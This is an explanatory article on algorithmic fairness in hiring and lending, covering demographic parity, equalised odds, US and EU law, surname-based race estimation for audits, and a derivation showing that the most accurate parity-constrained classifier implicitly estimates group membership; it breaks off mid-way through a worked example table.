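# Can training an AI to treat groups fairly teach it to infer group membership?

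## What fair treatment and inferring a group mean for an AI model

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, affect people of different races, genders or ages equally. According to *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, 90% of US employers use AI tools to sort and rank job seekers. Developers try to make these tools fairer through bias mitigation, which is any change to a model's data, training or use that aims to reduce unequal treatment of groups.

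Training a model to give groups equal results might also make it better at inferring which group each person belongs to, even when nobody supplies that information. Whether this happens depends on which kind of fairness the developer trains for, how they train for it, and what counts as inferring a group.

### A model that screens job applicants

A model that screens job applicants might receive each application as a set of numbers, compute a score between 0 and 1, and recommend the applicant if the score is above 0.5. A model that sorts cases into classes like this is called a classifier. It learns from past cases with known answers, called labels. Training adjusts the model's internal settings until its scores match the labels as closely as possible.

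Real screening models work much like this. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, all screened by models from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier using the game records of at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The models scored 41.8% of applications below 0.5. With 2,404 applications per position on average, a hiring manager was unlikely to look at those again.

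A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, on which decisions should not discriminate. For the US, the Stanford MS&E 125 course notes *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* list race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, though these vary by statute. In formulas, the protected attribute is S, which is 0 or 1 when there are two groups.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

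Demographic parity requires a model to select members of each group at the same rate. If Ŷ = 1 stands for a recommendation, the requirement is:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes this as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Under that rule, a practice attracts scrutiny when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Bommasani and colleagues also required the difference to be statistically significant.

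The result of such a test depends on which decisions it pools. Across all the pymetrics data, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which misses exact parity but passes the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as US guidelines require, and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions that had enough data. Stanford HAI explains that a tool can look balanced on average if it often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. All of these rates cover only the 40.2% of applicants who had reported their race.

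Demographic parity pays no attention to who is qualified. Equalised odds does. It requires the true-positive rate (the share of qualified applicants whom the model recommends) to be the same for each group, and likewise the false-positive rate (the share of unqualified applicants whom it recommends). With Y = 1 for a qualified applicant, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), the paper that introduced the criterion, writes it in this form:

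P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

A model can meet one criterion and fail the other. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 60 of the women and 20 of the men are qualified.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants whom the model recommends | 36 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants whom the model recommends | 4 | 24 |
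| Selection rate | 40% | 40% |
| True-positive rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 30% |

The model recommends 40 women and 40 men, so it satisfies demographic parity. But it recommends 80% of qualified men and only 60% of qualified women, and it recommends unqualified men at three times the rate of unqualified women.

Repairing this breaks the parity. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, the group's selection rate is:

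selection rate = (true-positive rate × p) + (false-positive rate × (1 − p))

Under equalised odds, women and men have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate, so the gap between their selection rates is (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × (share of women who are qualified − share of men who are qualified). With a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the gap is 0.55 × 0.40, or 22 percentage points, and the model recommends 53 of the 100 women and 31 of the 100 men. The gap closes only if the groups are equally qualified or if the model recommends qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless for screening. Even a perfect model, which recommends only the 60 qualified women and the 20 qualified men, violates demographic parity. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* counts this as a flaw of demographic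 parity.

A weakness of equalised odds is that it depends on the labels being correct. If "qualified" means "resembles the people we already employ", a model can satisfy the criterion and still reproduce any prejudice that shaped the current workforce. Demographic parity does not use the labels, which is one reason to prefer it where past decisions are suspect.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

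US law has two concepts of discrimination that roughly match the technical ones. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of group membership. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another.

For employers, both appear in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, in the section titled *Unlawful employment practices* in the U.S. Code (1995). The section bars employers from refusing to hire someone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also makes a practice with a disparate impact unlawful unless the employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Since 1991 it has also barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of those traits.

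Under the last rule, an employer who wants to close a gap in hiring rates may not lower the pass mark for the group that a test disadvantages. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, ask whether some fair models in effect do this by inferring a person's group and adjusting the score to match. They note that EU law leaves more room for such corrections.

The American doctrine of disparate impact is in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they push employers towards racial discrimination. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Private and state-law claims survive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes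 EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since asked the White House to review its proposal to withdraw the guidelines. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion gets the standard of proof wrong and misreads the statute, according to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

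### What a representation is

Many current models are neural networks, which process an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them, and passes a new list to the next layer. A list that the model computes from an input before it gives an answer is called a representation. The first layers of a screening model might pick up single words or single moves in a game. Later layers combine these into broader patterns, and the last layer condenses the whole application into the numbers the model uses to compute its score.

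In many classifiers, that final step multiplies each number in the last representation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose the representation has only two numbers. The first rises with relevant experience, and the second is high for women and low for men. If the second number's weight is zero, it doesn't affect the score, although anyone who looked inside the model could read off the applicant's gender. If the weight is above zero, women get extra points. Real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a trait such as gender is usually spread over many of them.

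### Where bias mitigation acts

Surveys of the field usually sort methods by whether they intervene before, during or after training. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers 341 publications, of which 123 deal with the data, 212 with the training and 56 with the finished model's outputs, with some counted more than once. To study inferred groups, it helps to treat methods that target the representation as a separate category and to add the alignment training of language models.

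A developer can change the training data without changing the learning procedure, either by giving some examples more weight than others or by changing their labels. Lohaus and colleagues study a relabelling method called massaging. An ordinary classifier first scores everybody. The developer then relabels the highest-scoring rejected members of the disadvantaged group as positive and the lowest-scoring accepted members of the advantaged group as negative. At full strength, this continues until both groups have the same fraction of positive labels. The developer then trains a new model on the altered data.

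Changes to the training objective alter what the model gets rewarded for. Normally training minimises prediction error alone. A fairness regulariser adds a penalty that grows with the gap between groups, for instance in this form:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (average score of women − average score of men)²

If women average 0.55 and men 0.35, the squared gap is 0.04, and a weight λ of 10 adds 0.4 to the loss. A higher λ means training will sacrifice more accuracy to close the gap. Another method, described in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the first model's output, and trains the first model to make that prediction fail.

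Massaging and the regulariser both require the developer to know each person's group during training, but the finished model receives only the application, not the group, as input. A constraint in training also does not guarantee equal results later. For example, outside researchers who inspected seven pymetrics models found that the training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact, yet Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in many positions.

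Methods that act on the representation are more ambitious. Fair representation learning tries to produce a list of numbers that contains no information about the protected attribute, so that any classifier built on it would be fair. Concept erasure edits a representation so that a chosen property can no longer be read from it. Lohaus and colleagues observe that fair representation learning typically reduces accuracy more than the other training methods do, because it has to work for every later use, not just one classifier.

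Changes to the outputs come after training. The screening model might recommend women who score above 0.5 and men who score above 0.4. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) notes that most such methods work with any model, because they change only its outputs. But separate cut-offs require a person or another model to supply the applicant's group when the decision is made, and in US hiring they conflict with the 1991 rule.

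Alignment training applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further to be helpful and harmless, using example answers and ratings of its own answers, and they discourage openly biased remarks. An employer can give such a model a CV and ask for an assessment. Alignment training mostly rewards acceptable wording. Unlike the regulariser, it usually has no term that measures the gap between two groups of applicants.

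### Three meanings of inferring a group

The claim that a model "infers group membership" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

**The group can be read from the model's internal state.** Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict, say, gender from that state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In the two-number example, the model may give the number for gender no weight when it computes the score.

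**The model's decisions depend on the group.** This means that an applicant's result would change if the model's internal estimate of the applicant's gender changed and everything else stayed the same. Selection rates alone are not enough to determine this. A model that scores only experience will select groups at different rates if their experience differs, and a model that adds points for one group may select them at equal rates.

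**The model can state the group when asked.** This applies only to models that answer in words. A screening classifier that returns only a score cannot state anyone's gender, even if a probe could easily detect it. A language model might name the likely gender of a CV's author and still give the same assessment to an otherwise identical CV from someone of another gender. It might also decline to guess the author's gender while its assessments still vary with gender.

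A model may therefore do one of these things without the others. But if a decision depends on an inferred group, information about that group must exist somewhere inside the model. A researcher may still miss it, because it could be in an earlier layer than the one examined or in a form too complicated for a simple probe to detect. Each experiment described below tests only some of these three things.

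### Two opposed expectations

Fairness training might be expected to make a model ignore groups. On this view, a model is unfair because it uses information about gender, either directly or through a proxy, which is data such as a surname from which the attribute can be guessed. Training for equal results should then push the model to drop that information, so a probe should find less of it. Fair representation learning explicitly aims to remove such information.

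The opposite expectation is that fairness training makes a model track groups to correct for them. If an accurate model at first recommends 60 women and 20 men from the applicants in the table, it could satisfy demographic parity by discarding all information that differs between women and men, but much of that information also separates qualified applicants from unqualified ones. It could instead keep the useful information, raise men's scores and lower women's. This loses less accuracy, but if the application does not say whether the applicant is a man or a woman, the model must estimate this from the rest of the application. Lohaus and colleagues describe the same two possibilities for networks trained towards demographic parity. The network can learn a representation that is independent of the protected attribute, or one that separates the groups so that it can in effect apply a different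 classifier to each.

Both expectations can be right, but for different methods. A regulariser penalises only the gap in scores, so the representation can still separate the groups. A method that removes gender from the representation works directly against that separation. Neither argument fully applies to alignment training, because a language model can learn to avoid biased wording without changing how it rates applicants.

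## How group membership is inferred when it has been left out of the data

The simplest way to try to make a model fair is to withhold the protected attribute from it, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. For example, a lender deletes the race column from its records and trains its model on the rest. Two applicants who differ only in race then get the same decision.

Leaving group membership out of the data is easy and resembles the legal ban on disparate treatment. But membership can often be inferred from the remaining data. Where it can't, the omission can hurt the people a lender meant to protect.

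### Redundant encoding

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, 2012) used the term "redundant encoding" for cases in which other data carry the same information as the protected attribute. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, 2016) applied the idea to American discrimination law.

A single column is sometimes enough to infer group membership. The Adult dataset, which fairness researchers often use, is an extract from a 1994 US population survey and has a column for family relationships. In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) removed this column before their experiments because the values "husband" and "wife" predict a person's sex almost perfectly.

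More often, no single column gives the group away, but many weak proxies do so together. Suppose that each fact in a person's record is true of 60% of women and 40% of men, and that the two groups are equally large. Someone who guesses "woman" whenever most of the facts are true will be right this often:

| Number of facts | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 51 | 93% |
| 101 | 98% |

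These figures assume that, within each sex, the facts are unrelated to each other. Real proxies overlap because a person's postcode, income and school partly reflect the same circumstances, so accuracy rises more slowly as more are added. Deleting proxies is still a poor remedy because there may be hundreds of them, each reveals little by itself, and many also help predict what the lender legitimately wants to know.

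A model can use redundant encoding without a separate step that estimates gender. If women in the past data repaid their loans more often than their other details would predict, training for accuracy alone rewards the model for using combinations of columns that track gender. A model may therefore infer groups without fairness training, so experiments on fairness training have to measure how much the training adds to this inference.

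### When hiding the group does harm

A feature can mean different things in different groups. In an example from Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, a bank knows one yes-or-no fact about each applicant. The two groups are the same size, and the fact is true of half of each. The chance of repayment is as follows:

| | Fact is false | Fact is true |
|---|---|---|
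| Group A | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Group B | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose the bank earns $200 from a loan that the borrower repays and loses $300 on a default. It then expects to profit only from applicants with more than a 60% chance of repaying. If it knows the groups, it lends to half of each and expects to earn about $33 per loan. If it doesn't, the fact doesn't help it predict repayment, and every applicant has a 50% chance of repaying. The bank would expect to lose $50 per loan, so it lends to nobody, which leaves both groups and the bank worse off. Ben-Porat and colleagues give having children as a real example of such a fact, since it goes with more time at work for men and less for women.

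Hiding group membership from a lender can also help a group. In another of their examples, the chance of repayment in group A is 60% if the fact is true and 40% if it is false, while in group B it is 100% and 0%. A default costs the bank twice what a repaid loan earns, so the bank lends only when the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that knows the groups lends to nobody in group A, although half of that group would repay. If the bank doesn't know the groups, it estimates an 80% chance of repayment for every applicant for whom the fact is true, and lends to all of them, including those in group A. Whether hiding membership helps or harms a group depends on how the remaining data relate to repayment in each group.

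Two policies suggest that the harm is more than theoretical. Ben-Porat and colleagues cite a study which found that American "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from seeing applicants' criminal records, reduced minorities' chances of getting a job. Ben-Porat and colleagues also note that insurers in the EU have had to ignore gender when setting premiums since December 2012, and that the gap between men's and women's premiums later grew. The use of proxies for the missing information could explain both outcomes, though the wider gap in premiums could have other causes.

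In the first bank example, the application contains no clue to the applicant's group. If it did, a model could estimate the group, and the bank could resume some of its lending. Inferring the group would then benefit the borrowers as well as the bank.

### Why auditors and developers infer groups on purpose

The correlations that let a model infer group membership when it has been left out of the data are also useful to people who check models for bias. To measure a gap between two groups, they need to know, at least approximately, who belongs to each. Training with a fairness regulariser has the same requirement.

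Organisations often lack data on group membership. Fabris and colleagues list several reasons, including legal bans on collecting it, policies of gathering as little personal data as possible, and fear of bad publicity. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but for loans other than mortgages its rules generally also forbid them to record an applicant's race, according to Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. For mortgages, another federal law requires lenders to collect and report applicants' race.

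The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that oversees consumer lending, estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses when it was missing from the data. The agency used this method to support a 2013 case against the car lender Ally that cost the company $98 million (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). The case was controversial, partly because the method appeared to exaggerate racial gaps, and congressional staff published a report calling the method "junk science". Although regulators could use the estimates to check lenders' decisions, lenders could not use them to make those decisions.

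### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The CFPB's method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has a given surname, which the US Census Bureau publishes, and adjusts it for where the person lives. For a person with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to racial group r is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

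P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(g | r) is the share of the group's entire population that lives in the area. The sum runs over all groups, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Here is the calculation for an invented surname and area, with only two groups:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 70% | 30% |
| Share of the group's population who live in the area | 0.01% | 0.08% |
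| Product | 0.00007 | 0.00024 |
| Probability for this person | 23% | 77% |

The surname alone would suggest that the person is White, but the address reverses the estimate. If the same person lived in an area that is home to 0.04% of the White population and 0.01% of the Black population, the probability that they are Black would be about 10%.

The formula does not use the area's racial make-up directly, because the surname shares already reflect the overall size of each group, and using the make-up would count that size twice.

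An extended version, BIFSG, also uses first names. It multiplies each product by the share of the group's members who have that first name. If the first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, the probability of being Black in the example rises from 77% to 87%.

BISG assumes that, within a racial group, surname and address are unrelated. As *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) puts it, once we know a person is White, learning that their surname is Smith should not help us predict where they live. The assumption is not quite true, since relatives who share a surname often live near each other.

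The method also needs data that may not exist. According to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), about 10% of people have surnames missing from the census table. Standard BISG assigns them the national racial distribution. The paper instead uses predictions from a model trained on the listed surnames. *ℓBISG* (2026) introduces a version that needs only lists of names from each group, not a full table of surnames by race. Such improvements make audits possible in more places, but also make it easier for anyone else to infer race there.

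### How often the estimates are wrong

Some US states record voters' self-reported race, which lets researchers check the estimates. BISG misclassified 15.1% of voters in Florida, according to *STRATA* (2025), a paper on a rival method. The error rate differed greatly between groups.

Xin and colleagues used BIFSG to assign 1.85 million voters in North Carolina to their most probable group. About 81% of the labels were correct. The counts they report give these results for people who described themselves as belonging to each group:

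| Self-reported group | Labelled correctly | Labelled White |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 91% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 13% |
| Black | 65% | 32% |
| Asian | 57% | 21% |

Almost a third of Black voters were labelled White, and 82,036 White voters were labelled Black. Those 82,036 were only 7% of White voters but 22% of everyone labelled Black, because there were so many White voters.

*STRATA* notes that BISG often labels members of racial minorities as White if they live in affluent neighbourhoods. An auditor who relies on these labels will therefore tend to count better-off Black borrowers as White.

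Marriage also makes accuracy differ between men and women. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, examined the voter files of more than 38 million people in six southern states. BIFSG was correct for 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and for 85.8% of Hispanic men but only 79.0% of Hispanic women. Among Black voters, it was slightly more accurate for women (77.8%) than for men (76.0%). Both figures are well above the 65% that Xin and colleagues found in North Carolina. Part of the difference may be that Dasanaike used the make-up of individual census blocks, while Xin and colleagues used much larger postal areas.

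Many women take their husband's surname, so BIFSG tends to assign them to his group. To test this explanation, Dasanaike looked at women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. BIFSG classified 10.9% of the Hispanic women correctly using their current surname and 50.6% using their earlier one. For Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. Among women whose partner belonged to the same racial group, the earlier surname was no better than the current one. Married surnames account for only part of the difference in accuracy between men and women. When Dasanaike excluded all women who shared a surname with a partner of another race, the gap among Asian voters fell from 9.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

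### How the errors distort measured gaps

An auditor can turn probabilities into labels by setting a cut-off, such as assigning people to a group if their probability of belonging to it is above 50%. Chen and colleagues show how this can exaggerate a gap between groups. In their example, a high-income neighbourhood has 70 loan applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. The bank approves everybody in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second, so the true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who knows only the addresses will label everybody in the high-income neighbourhood as advantaged and everybody else as disadvantaged. The measured rates are then 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 percentage points.

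Chen and colleagues propose weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group instead. Each applicant from the high-income neighbourhood counts as 70% of an advantaged person and 30% of a disadvantaged one. In this example, weighting gives the correct gap of 40 points, because the bank treats applicants from the same neighbourhood alike.

It fails if the bank discriminates between applicants from the same neighbourhood. For example, the bank might approve 80% of advantaged and 60% of disadvantaged applicants in the high-income neighbourhood, and 40% and 20% in the lower-income one.

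| Method | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True group membership | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| Labels with a cut-off | 74% | 26% | 48 points |
| Weighting by probability | 59.6% | 40.4% | 19.2 points |

Weighting divides every approval between the groups according to the neighbourhood's make-up, so it cannot show that the bank favoured one neighbour over another, and here it misses almost half of the gap.

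Chen and colleagues found the same thing in real data, using about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded the applicants' race. They estimated race from location alone, because the public files omit names. Cut-offs overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement larger. The choice of cut-off can thus change the measured gap considerably, and an auditor without the true labels cannot tell which cut-off is best.

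*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* identifies the general condition for standard BISG estimates to be unbiased. People with the same surname, address and other recorded details must have the same outcomes on average, whatever their race. An audit for discrimination cannot safely assume this, because the audit is partly meant to test it.

BIRDiE, a statistical correction, instead assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, location and the other recorded details are known. Surnames taken at marriage can violate this assumption. Dasanaike found that Asian and Hispanic women who share a surname with a partner of another race differ politically from other women of their own group. As a result, BIRDiE nearly doubled the estimated gender gap in party preference among Asian voters.

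Many audits use regression, a method that estimates the gap between groups while holding other factors constant. Xin and colleagues tested how much wrong labels affect its results by matching North Carolina voters to the average car insurance premium for their postal area, age and gender. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters when the regression used self-reported race, and $3.42 higher when it used inferred race. For Asian voters, using inferred race shrank the gap from $2.04 to $1.77.

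Inferring race affects the measured gap in two opposing ways. The group labelled Black includes many White people, who pull its average towards that of White voters. This alone would have reduced the gap for Black voters to $1.71. But both the labels and premiums depend on where people live. A White person in a mostly Black area with high premiums is more likely to be labelled Black, and a Black person in a mostly White area with lower premiums is more likely to be labelled White. This widens the gap, and for Black voters it outweighed the first effect. After Xin and colleagues accounted for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

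These errors affect training as well as audits. If a developer uses inferred labels in a fairness regulariser, it closes the gap between the groups as labelled but may leave a gap between the real groups. Fabris and colleagues cite studies in which fairness methods made a model less fair when the group labels were unreliable.

### Estimating shares instead of classifying people

A tool that estimates race for an audit could also be used to discriminate. A lender with a BISG score for each applicant could reject people who are probably Black, or charge them more, without asking about race. The people whose race is estimated have not agreed to this and may not know about it. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) still uses BISG to measure bias but adds privacy protection around the estimates.

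An auditor can calculate approval rates by gender from the share of women among approved applicants and the share among rejected ones, without knowing which applicants are women. Fabris and colleagues suggest estimating these shares directly, which is called quantification.

Suppose a bank approves 400 of 1,000 applicants, and women are 30% of the approved and 50% of the rejected. Then the bank approved 120 of 420 women (28.6%) and 280 of 580 men (48.3%), a gap of about 20 percentage points.

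To estimate the shares, the auditor needs a smaller set of people who have disclosed their gender, perhaps in a voluntary survey. The simplest method trains a classifier on this set, applies it to the bank's applicants and counts the results. If the classifier correctly labels 70% of women but mislabels 20% of men as women, it will count 35% of the approved applicants and 45% of the rejected ones as women. The gap will then appear to be only 10 points.

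Because the auditor can measure the classifier's error rates on the people who disclosed their gender, a simple correction is available:

true share = (counted share − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For the approved applicants this gives (0.35 − 0.20) ÷ (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.30, and for the rejected ones (0.45 − 0.20) ÷ 0.50 = 0.50. Both results are correct, although the classifier is wrong about many individuals. The correction works even if the bank's applicants include a much higher or lower share of women than the survey did, as long as the error rates stay the same.

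The most accurate method in the tests by Fabris and colleagues, called SLD, repeats two steps. It estimates the overall share of women from the individual probabilities, then adjusts the individual probabilities to fit that share, and continues until the numbers settle. The researchers tested it on three datasets, deliberately changing the mix of groups between the disclosed sample and the people under audit. The average errors in the estimated gap, in percentage points, were:

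| Dataset and attribute | Classify and count | Weighting by probability | SLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 38.2 | 29.9 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS, criminal defendants (race) | 54.1 | 33.7 | 16.9 |
| Credit card customers (sex) | 34.5 | 32.5 | 19.0 |

SLD was the best method on all three datasets, but its error on two of them was 17 to 19 points, as large as many of the gaps an auditor would want to find. However, the test was severe. On the Adult data, the true gap varied from 70 points in favour of women to 90 points in favour of men, and an auditor would rarely face so much variation.

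Fabris and colleagues also report that two of the methods measured gaps precisely but identified individuals' groups poorly. An audit can therefore be accurate without an accurate list of who belongs to which group. The privacy protection is still incomplete, because the methods train a classifier that scores individuals as an intermediate step, and the auditor needs some people to disclose their group.

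### The rules in the European Union

EU data protection law forbids organisations from processing certain sensitive data, such as racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and health, unless an exception applies. Gender and age are not among these data, so organisations can use them for audits under the ordinary rules for personal data.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, created an exception that allowed sensitive data to be used to detect and correct bias. At first it covered only providers (the organisations that develop an AI system or have it developed) of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they had to delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias.

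An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has widened the exception. The EU published it on 24 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and it entered into force three days later. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems they did not build, among others, according to the newsletter Digital Policy Alert. A bank that buys a credit model can therefore use the exception to test the model on its own customers. The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting or reducing bias, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP explains in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Europe's data protection authorities had asked for that condition in January 2026, along with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported.

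Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has also banned AI systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets and for some police work. Gender and age are again not on the list. Surnames and addresses are not biometric data, so the ban does not cover methods like BISG.

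The Act defines biometric categorisation by its purpose of assigning people to categories. A face-based classifier that separates racial groups internally but outputs only something else, such as a score, probably falls outside the ban. In that case, the ban would not stop fairness training from making a model better at distinguishing racial groups.

### The rules in American lending and insurance

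US federal regulators have abandoned the kind of audit for which the CFPB used BISG. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule stating that the ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July (Government Accountability Office, 2026). It also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups.

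In the spring, before the rule took effect, the CFPB told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, the law firm Venable reports in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has also removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its fair lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

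Disparate impact claims remain possible under other laws. The Fair Housing Act still covers home loans, and state laws such as New Jersey's are unaffected, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the rule to have the largest effects in areas such as credit cards, personal loans and car finance. Lenders in those areas generally have no record of race, so an audit depends on inferring it. Mortgage lenders, who still face federal disparate impact claims, already collect race directly. The rule may not last. A lawsuit in federal court in Washington, D.C., seeks to overturn it, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

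Insurance regulation has been moving in the opposite direction. Xin and colleagues describe a testing framework in Colorado, still a draft when they wrote in March 2026, and a circular letter from New York's insurance regulator. Both allow for the possibility that insurers will infer protected attributes to test their models for unfair discrimination. The paper's results for car premiums suggest that such tests could overstate the gap for one group and understate it for another, even within the same set of customers.

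## Why the most accurate rule with equal outcomes estimates group membership

Auditors deliberately use proxies to estimate a person's group. Training a model to select groups at equal rates can unintentionally produce the same kind of estimate. A short proof shows that, among all rules that meet demographic parity without receiving the protected attribute, the most accurate one generally estimates each person's group and adjusts the cut-off accordingly.

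### Deriving the rule

Let x stand for everything a model knows about an applicant, such as the contents of a CV. Two probabilities matter:

- η(x) is the chance that an applicant with features x is qualified.
- q(x) is the chance that this applicant belongs to group 1. The chance of belonging to group 0 is 1 − q(x).

The two groups make up fractions p1 and p0 of all applicants. A rule f, which may use only x, assigns 1 to applicants it accepts and 0 to those it rejects.

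Accepting an applicant is correct with probability η(x), and rejecting is correct with probability 1 − η(x). Accepting instead of rejecting therefore changes the chance of a correct decision by 2η(x) − 1. If E stands for the average over all applicants, a rule's accuracy is:

accuracy = E[1 − η(x)] + E[f(x) × (2η(x) − 1)]

Without a fairness constraint, the best rule accepts everyone whose η(x) is above 1/2. It has no use for q(x).

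Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. An accepted applicant counts towards group 1's rate with probability q(x) and towards group 0's rate with probability 1 − q(x). The gap between the rates is therefore:

rate of group 1 − rate of group 0 = E[f(x) × Δ(x)], with Δ(x) = q(x)/p1 − (1 − q(x))/p0

Δ(x) is positive for applicants who are more likely than average to belong to group 1, and negative for those who are less likely.

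The standard way to maximise one quantity while holding another at zero is to combine them in a sum called a Lagrangian:

L = accuracy + λ × gap = E[1 − η(x)] + E[f(x) × (2η(x) − 1 + λΔ(x))]

Here λ is the constraint's multiplier, which takes whatever value brings the gap to zero. (It is related to the weight λ of a fairness regulariser, but a developer sets that weight by hand.) Each applicant contributes separately to L, so L is highest when the rule accepts exactly those applicants for whom 2η(x) − 1 + λΔ(x) is positive. In other words:

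accept if η(x) > 1/2 − (λ/2) × Δ(x)

No rule that meets parity can be more accurate than this one, because this one has the highest possible L, and L equals accuracy when the gap is zero. If many applicants fall exactly on the cut-off, bringing the gap to zero may require a lottery among them.

The cut-off now depends on q(x), which is an estimate of the hidden group. Rearranging the formula shows how:

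cut-off = q(x) × (1/2 − λ/(2 × p1)) + (1 − q(x)) × (1/2 + λ/(2 × p0))

The two brackets are separate cut-offs for group 1 and group 0, and the rule averages them, weighting each by the probability that the applicant belongs to that group. If the features determine the group, q(x) is always 0 or 1, and the rule applies a different cut-off to each group.

The correction disappears if the unconstrained rule already selects the groups at equal rates, because λ is then zero. This is always the case when the features contain no information about group membership.

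### A worked example

Suppose 400 people apply, 200 from each group, and they come in four equally common types:

| Type | Chance of being qualified, η | Chance of being in group 1, q | Members in group 1 | Members in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 20 | 80 |
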